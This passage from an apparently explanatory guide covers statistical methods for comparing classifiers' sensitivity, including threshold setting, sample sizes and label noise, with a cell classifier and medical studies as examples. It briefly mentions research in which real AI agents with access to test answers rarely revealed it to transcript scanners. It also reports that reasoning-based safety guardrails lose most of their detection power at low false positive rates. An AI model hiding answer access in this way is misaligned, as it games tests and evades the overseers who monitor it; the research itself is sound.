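In a same-case comparison, a much better shortcut is to run both classifiers on unlabelled items and have reviewers label only those on which the classifiers disagree. This works because McNemar's test uses only the discordant positives, which are the positives that exactly one classifier flags. If 20% of positives are discordant, the BT-20 comparison needs 68 positives. If 2% of items are positive and each classifier has a false positive rate of 3%, the tester has to run both classifiers on about 3,400 items, but reviewers label at most about 215 of them. The reviewers shouldn't know which classifier flagged an item. If they also label the items that both classifiers flagged, the tester can calculate the ratio of the two sensitivities. Calculating the difference in percentage points also requires an estimate of how many positives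 both classifiers missed.

Enrichment can also change the mix of easy and hard positives. Suppose half of all positives are easy, and the old classifier detects 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, for a sensitivity of 0.75. The new classifier detects 95% and 85%, for a sensitivity of 0.90. If the tester collects positives from a source where 80% are easy, the old classifier's sensitivity rises to 0.87 and the new one's to 0.93. The improvement shrinks from 15 points to 6, and showing it with a separate test set for each classifier takes 392 positives per classifier instead of 100.

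Artificial positives are especially likely to be easy to detect. Mohl and colleagues made some to develop their scanners, for instance by giving an agent the answer and telling it to reveal that it had it. The scanners flagged almost all of these cases, but real agents with access to the answer rarely showed it so clearly. The researchers therefore kept artificial positives out of the final test.

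Selection can also distort the results for negatives. Monti and colleagues describe early breast MRI studies from the 1990s that included only the few patients whom doctors had sent for a biopsy. The studies left out lesions that looked harmless on the scan, and MRI kept a reputation for false alarms for about twenty years.

### Comparing at a fixed false positive rate

Most classifiers calculate a score and label an item positive if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity, but it also raises the false positive rate.

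For example, suppose the old BT-20 classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for BT-20 cells and one for all other cells. A sensitivity of 0.75 at a false positive rate of 3% puts the centres of the curves 2.56 standard deviations apart. Lowering the threshold by 0.61 standard deviations raises the sensitivity to 0.90, which the group hopes to get from its new instrument, but also raises the false positive rate to 10%. A tester who compared only sensitivities would conclude that the classifier had improved, although it is no better at telling the cells apart.

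The comparison should therefore hold the false positive rate fixed:

1. Before the test, choose the false positive rate that users can accept.
2. Run each classifier on negatives that will not be in the test, and set its threshold so that it wrongly flags that share of them.
3. Freeze both thresholds.
4. Compare the sensitivities on the test positives, and check the false positive rates on new negatives.

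Both classifiers need the same mix of negatives in step 2. If half the negatives were red blood cells that the classifier never mistakes for BT-20, an overall false positive rate of 3% would allow 6% among the other half. The old classifier could then use a lower threshold and reach a sensitivity of 0.84 without any other change.

Step 2 also takes many negatives. Suppose the target is 1%, and the tester sets the threshold so that 3 of 300 negatives exceed it. By the exact method, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. With the bell curves above, sensitivity would be 0.59 at exactly 1%, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.75 over that interval. Two identical classifiers with thresholds set on different sets of negatives could easily appear to differ by more than the 15 points the group is looking for, and testing more positives would only make the false difference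 look more certain.

With 30 false positives among 3,000 negatives, the range for the true rate narrows to between 0.7% and 1.4%, and the range for the sensitivity to between 0.53 and 0.64. Using the same negatives for both classifiers also helps, because the classifiers then share some of the error. Negatives are easy to find when positives are rare. The 5,000 random items that yield 100 positives also yield 4,900 negatives, and the tester can reserve some of these for choosing the thresholds.

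### When reasoning helps accuracy but hurts sensitivity

Which of two classifiers is more sensitive can depend on the false positive rate at which they are compared. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found this with language models that detect unsafe text or false statements. They had each model give its verdict either directly or after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning generally improved accuracy. But when they set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, a model trained to detect unsafe text found 40.0% of it without reasoning and only 13.8% with reasoning.

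At its normal threshold, the same model with reasoning found 76.9% of unsafe text, but it also flagged 15.3% of harmless text. That false positive rate would be hard to accept in a service that blocks flagged requests.

Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to overconfidence. They used the probability the model assigned to "unsafe" as its score. With reasoning, most scores were close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, the model's probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% before reasoning to 99% by the end. A stricter threshold cannot remove such errors without also removing most correct detections.

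*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model that checks text and images. When the model used reasoning, 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1%. The study tested only one reasoning model, so its support is modest.

The effect does not appear on every data set. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, one of Chegini and colleagues' models detected 70.6% of false answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, again at a false positive rate of 1%. Reasoning produced few false alarms on these questions even at the normal threshold. Averaging the scores from the two modes, with and without reasoning, raised the detection rate to 79.2%. On the other data sets, the average generally did about as well as the better mode.

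These models are no longer current, and newer ones may produce more useful scores. A planner can check this before the test by looking at the scores on development data. If most scores are identical, there may be no threshold that gives the chosen false positive rate. The planner then has to plan for the improvement expected at a rate the classifier can achieve.

### When sensitivity and specificity must both pass

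Some plans require the new classifier to improve both sensitivity and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. As with a classifier that has to improve on two cell types, alpha needs no correction, but two tests with a power of 0.80 each succeed together only 64% of the time. (Positives and negatives are different cases, so the two results are independent once the thresholds are fixed.)

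A common solution is to plan each test for a power of 0.90, which gives a power of 0.81 for both together. The planner calculates the number of positives and negatives needed, divides each by its share of the population, and uses the larger total. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* applies this method to the PET/CT study of pancreatic cancer. The sensitivity test needs 74 patients with cancer, and the specificity test needs 47 without it. Since 47% of patients have cancer, the sensitivity test requires 157 patients in all and the specificity test requires 88. A study with 157 patients therefore has more power for specificity than it needs.

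The same article recommends dividing the power unequally, so that both tests require the same total. Suppose that 2% of items are positive, and that the new BT-20 classifier should raise sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.90 and reduce the false positive rate from 3% to 2%. With separate test sets, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Plan | Items per classifier | Power for sensitivity | Power for specificity | Power for both |
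|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity test planned for 0.80 | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Both tests planned for at least 0.90 | 6,650 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Power divided to reach 0.80 for both | 5,900 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Many users only need assurance that the new classifier won't raise many more false alarms. The second test can then be a non-inferiority test, which shows that the false positive rate has not risen by more than a chosen margin. If both classifiers have a true rate of 3% and the margin is one percentage point, the test needs about 4,570 negatives per classifier for a power of 0.80. A comparison at a fixed false positive rate needs some check of this kind, because the thresholds may give different false positive rates on new negatives than they did on the old ones.

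### How wrong labels hide an improvement

The people who decide which items are positive are sometimes wrong. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) uses "apparent sensitivity" to mean a classifier's sensitivity measured against imperfect labels.

Let λ be the share of items labelled positive that really are positive, and let f be the classifier's false positive rate. If the errors in the labels have nothing to do with the classifier's errors, then

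apparent sensitivity = λ · p + (1 − λ) · f

If both classifiers have the same false positive rate, the second term cancels and the apparent improvement is λ · delta. Suppose one in ten items labelled BT-20 is really another type of cell, and f is 0.03. The old classifier's sensitivity then appears to be 0.68 instead of 0.75, and the new one's 0.81 instead of 0.90. The apparent improvement shrinks from 15 points to 13.5. The difference is smaller and the results vary more, so the number of cases needed per classifier rises from 100 to 163.

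The damage is greater when positives are rare, because the few negatives that even a careful labeller gets wrong then make up a large share of the items labelled positive. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a language model that reads radiologists' reports and labels scans as positive or negative. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels were right for every positive but only 90% of negatives, a perfect classifier appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%. The formula agrees: among 1,000 patients there are 100 true positives and 90 false ones, so λ is 100/190 = 0.53. (The paper's abstract gives 95% instead of 90%, but that would lead to 69%.)

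Suppose 2% of items are positive, and the labeller recognises 95% of positives and 99% of negatives. Among 5,000 items, 95 true positives and 49 negatives receive a positive label, so λ is 0.66. The apparent improvement is just under 10 points, and each classifier needs about 395 items labelled positive. Finding that many takes about 13,700 items per classifier, compared with 5,000 if the labels were perfect.

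The formula fails if the labeller and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes. Chavoshi and colleagues calculated the extremes for a classifier with a true sensitivity of 80%, when 30% of patients had the disease and the labels were right for 90% of positives and negatives. The apparent sensitivity could be anywhere from 61.8% to 81.6%, depending on how much the errors overlapped. This can bias a comparison. If the labels came from a program similar to the old classifier, for example, the old classifier would get credit for mistakes it shared with that program. The same may happen when people see a classifier's output before they label a case. Mohl and colleagues let their reviewers see the scanners' output for the test transcripts, and they acknowledge that the reviewers may have missed some flaws.

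When positives are rare, rechecking the items labelled positive takes little work. In the example with 5,000 items, an expert would have to recheck only 144 to find the 49 that were labelled positive by mistake. This would not find the five positives that the labeller overlooked, but they bias the comparison only if they are unusually hard or easy for one of the classifiers. The expert should recheck all 144 without knowing either classifier's results. If the group rechecked only the items that its new classifier had missed, every correction would favour the new classifier.
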